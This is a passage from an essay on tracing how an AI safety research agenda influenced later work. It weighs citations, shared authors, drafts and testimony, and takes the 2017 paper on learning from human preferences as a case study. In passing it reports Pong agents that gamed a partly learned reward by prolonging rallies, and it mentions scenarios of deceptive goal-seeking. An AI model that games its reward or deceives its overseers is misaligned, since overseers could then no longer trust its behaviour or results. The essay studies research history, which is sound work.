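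Many citations from one research group may also be only weak evidence of descent. Suppose a group has published ten papers on one of the problems, and all ten cite the agenda in their introductions. The group probably reuses the same opening paragraph and reference list, so the ten citations are worth little more than one. If each were separate evidence, together they would raise the probability of descent from 50% to over 92%.

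The 2% is the most important of the invented numbers. It would be higher for any definition that people find convenient to adopt after they have done their work. A mathematician who already had a method for making agents accept shutdown could test it against the five conditions in *Corrigibility*. The citation would be substantive, because the results would refer to the conditions, but the method would not have come from them. If 10% of independent papers used a definition in this way, its use would raise the probability to 80%.

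### Influence without a citation

By this calculation, a paper that does not cite the agenda has a 25% chance of being a descendant. That chance would be close to zero if every paper met the ideal of the information scientist Manfred Kochen, whom Nicolaisen quotes in *Citation Analysis*. Kochen's ideal paper would "explicitly cite every past publication to which it owes an intellectual debt". Real papers fall well short of this. In the 1980s, Michael and Barbara MacRoberts read a sample of papers on the history of genetics and looked for influences that a knowledgeable reader could detect in the text. They estimated that the reference lists covered only about 30% of these influences. Detecting an uncited influence takes judgement, so another reader might have reached a different figure, but the gap is large.

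An idea can become so familiar that people use it without naming its source, and eventually without knowing it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this obliteration by incorporation. The 2020 paper on side effects that no longer cited *Concrete Problems* may be an early example, although its authors had cited it before and simply had a more recent method to build on. As an idea spreads, its descendants cite the source less often, so a missing citation becomes weaker evidence that a paper is independent. If only 50% of descendants and 40% of independent papers still cited the agenda, a paper without a citation would have a 45% chance of being a descendant, close to the starting 50%.

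Some influences never had a citable form. Ngo mentions a long document that Amodei wrote around 2018 and never released, arguing that AI would improve mainly through more computing power. People who read it may have changed their research plans, but nobody outside could have cited it. Researchers may also absorb assumptions from the people around them. Nicolaisen warns that some of these are so much a part of a researcher's life and culture that the researcher is partly or wholly unaware of them. A student who joined a safety team in 2022 would have heard colleagues talk about reward hacking from the first week and might never have wondered where the idea came from.

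An agenda can also influence later research through its authors, who know its ideas without having to read the paper. Christiano and Amodei later worked on training AI systems with human feedback at OpenAI, and Amodei led the scaling of the language model GPT-3. Schulman, another author of *Concrete Problems*, also worked at OpenAI, and by 2021 he was working on WebGPT, a language model that could search the internet. Ngo describes WebGPT as the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

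Tracing descent through shared authors can easily overstate the agenda's influence. According to Ngo, Schulman was sympathetic enough to safety to co-write the agenda but worked primarily on reinforcement learning. If everything its six authors did after June 2016 counted as the agenda's legacy, ChatGPT would be one of its descendants. Shared authors show that the later team knew the agenda, but not that the team got its idea there, since the agenda and the idea may both come from something the same person already believed.

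A missing citation should count as some evidence against descent, since otherwise nobody could disprove a claim of descent. Anyone who thinks an agenda influenced a paper that doesn't cite it should be able to suggest how, for instance through a colleague, a talk or a piece of software, and then look for traces of that.

### Learning from human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is a good test case. It appeared a year after *Concrete Problems*, shares two authors with it, and helped start the line of work now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers later used to make language models follow instructions.

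They wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody can write down a reward. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by giving every moment a score *r̂*, so that

P(first clip preferred) = exp(Σ*r̂*₁) / (exp(Σ*r̂*₁) + exp(Σ*r̂*₂))

Here Σ*r̂*₁ and Σ*r̂*₂ are the total scores of the two clips. If the totals are 3 and 2, the network assigns a 73% probability to the person preferring the first clip. The agent learns to maximise its predicted score, and its new behaviour supplies new clips to compare. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents came close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

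Christiano and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* twice. The first citation, alongside works by Bostrom and Russell, supports a sentence about recent concerns that AI systems' objectives may not match our values. Either of the other two works would have been enough. The second citation is the only reference for a remark that maximising a partly learned reward can lead to bizarre behaviour. The remark concerns an experiment in which they collected all the human comparisons at the beginning of training, and the network learned only part of the real reward. In the video game Pong, some agents that maximised this partial reward learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. Many papers on badly specified rewards could have supported the remark, and the experiment does not depend on it.

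Under the two tests, both citations are ceremonial. On the invented numbers above, that would give the paper a 42% chance of being a descendant. A comparison of the two texts suggests a closer relationship:

| Feature | *Concrete Problems* (2016) | The 2017 paper | Source credited in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Train a model to predict it | Does this | Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014), for the basic approach |
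| Choice of questions | Let the agent ask for the most useful feedback | Picks pairs of clips on which several predictors disagree | Daniel and colleagues (2014), for a similar method |
| What the person provides | The reward itself, on a few occasions | A choice between two clips | Wilson and colleagues (2012) |
| Test tasks | Balancing a pole or swinging up a pendulum, then Atari games, then perhaps robot locomotion | Pole balancing, Atari games and simulated robots | Two standard collections of test environments |
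| Fixing the reward model in advance | Warns that it can then learn nothing more | Tests this and finds that it works badly | None |

The last column makes it less likely that the 2017 team carried out most of the 2016 plan, despite the similarities between the second and third columns. Christiano and colleagues had older sources for the main parts of the method, and the 2016 proposal does not include their most distinctive choice, asking people to compare short clips. The shared test tasks are weak evidence of descent, because almost everyone in deep reinforcement learning was using Atari games and simulated robots at the time. The best match is in the last row, where the experiment bears out a warning from 2016. If Christiano and colleagues had cited *Concrete Problems* for that warning, the citation could reasonably have been called substantive.

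Other researchers placed the paper in the older technical tradition. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes it as one of two works that extended earlier preference-based methods to deep learning. Christiano and colleagues describe their contribution similarly. Akrour's team had worked with simple tasks and hand-designed features, and had asked people to judge whole runs. The 2017 experiments collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons but used less than ten times as much human time, because the clips were short.

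One of the authors, Christiano (2023), also says in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he already believed in 2015, when he first wrote about the topic, that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it on their evaluations. Before 2017, he recalls, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive for this to be practical, and he wanted to show otherwise. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Amodei, persuaded him to use real people at once. His history of the project does not mention *Concrete Problems*.

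This account fits the footnote in the agenda. The informal essay it relies on appeared on a blog about AI control where Christiano published at the time, so he presumably wrote it. Most likely, the agenda and the 2017 paper both grew out of ideas Christiano already had, rather than the paper growing out of the agenda, and the technique came from Akrour, Wilson and others. Working on the agenda may have helped in some other way, perhaps by bringing Christiano and Amodei together, but that would be an effect of the collaboration and not of the published paper.

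The later history of RLHF also depended on people. According to Christiano, Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and later led a team that applied the method to language models. Christiano then took over the team, and some of its members began to use the results in products. Citations link the papers from these projects, but so do a shared employer, shared software and several shared authors, any of which would have carried the method forward.

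Christiano also thinks it became increasingly certain that somebody would develop RLHF. Oliver Habryka replied that he doubted this for language models, because no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF process by the time ChatGPT came out, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. They were arguing about whether RLHF research had sped up dangerous progress, but their disagreement also matters for intellectual descent. If Christiano is right, the agenda and the 2017 paper could only have affected when RLHF arrived and what it looked like, not whether somebody developed it.

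### Descent, rediscovery and relabelling

A paper can also cite the agenda because of rediscovery or relabelling rather than descent. In a rediscovery, someone reaches an idea independently and finds the agenda afterwards, perhaps when a reviewer mentions it. In a relabelling, someone already doing the work starts to describe it in the agenda's terms once those become popular. In the example, the 70% of independent papers that cite the agenda would include many cases of both.

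Dates can't establish descent, but they can rule it out when the supposed descendant is older than its ancestor, as alignment research is older than *Concrete Problems*. When the gap is as short as the five weeks between *Concrete Problems* and the agenda by Taylor and colleagues, most of the later text was probably written before the earlier paper appeared. The relevant date is that of the idea, which may be earlier than that of the work cited for it. Roytburg and Miller connect reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive goal-seeking and cite a book from 2025. Yudkowsky had published such ideas long before, but that book can't show what was available to anyone writing an agenda in 2016.

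Earlier sources matter because two texts can resemble each other by drawing on the same older work. In the 2017 paper, Akrour and Wilson account for most of the resemblance in method, which leaves less for the agenda to explain. The same check would help with any paper on safe exploration or distributional shift. If everything it shares with *Concrete Problems* is also in the older work that *Concrete Problems* reviews, the agenda may have done no more than point to that work.

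Drafts are useful evidence of intellectual descent, and preprint servers often keep every version of a paper, but people rarely look at them. If the first version contains the full method and a citation to the agenda appears only in the second, the authors probably added it to please a reviewer or reach a new audience. A citation in the first version proves less, since people write introductions last and may have added it after finishing the work. Project proposals and early notes would be better evidence, because they show what the authors had in mind before they had results to explain.

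Testimony is the most direct evidence of what influenced someone, but Nicolaisen doubts that it is conclusive. He argues that authors can say why they cited a work but may not know what made it seem relevant. They may also have something to defend. Christiano was answering critics who thought his work on RLHF had done harm, and Ngo was writing to hold alignment researchers to account for speeding up AI. Still, what Christiano says about intellectual descent is fairly credible because he had little to gain from it. He credits Amodei with the decision to use real human feedback, and whether the idea dates from 2015 or 2016 doesn't affect his defence.

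The most demanding test of descent is whether the new design includes choices that would be hard to explain if the authors had never seen the agenda. The 2025 proofs about shutdown pass easily, because the same five conditions would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The 2017 paper does not clearly pass, since each of its main choices has another source or an obvious practical reason. Ngo makes a similar complaint about the later papers that applied RLHF to language models. He sees very little in them that "a prescient capabilities-maximizer" would have done differently. If he is right, concern for safety may explain why the researchers chose the project, but it had little effect on what they built.

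Relabelling is easiest to detect by comparing an author's work before and after the agenda appeared. Suppose someone published a method for cautious robot control in 2014 and an improved version in 2018, and the second paper calls the problem "safe exploration" and cites *Concrete Problems*. If the mathematics directly extends the 2014 method and only the introduction reflects the agenda, the agenda affected how the author presented the work. If the author also began to test for irreversible mistakes, which the first paper had ignored, the agenda may have changed the research as well.

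The same can happen to whole projects. Ngo remembers Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, giving reasons to regard WebGPT as alignment research, roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment apparently joined because of those reasons. If so, they were recruited by a safety argument to a project that might have gone ahead without one. A paper from such a project could cite the agenda sincerely, but the citation would not be evidence of where the design came from.
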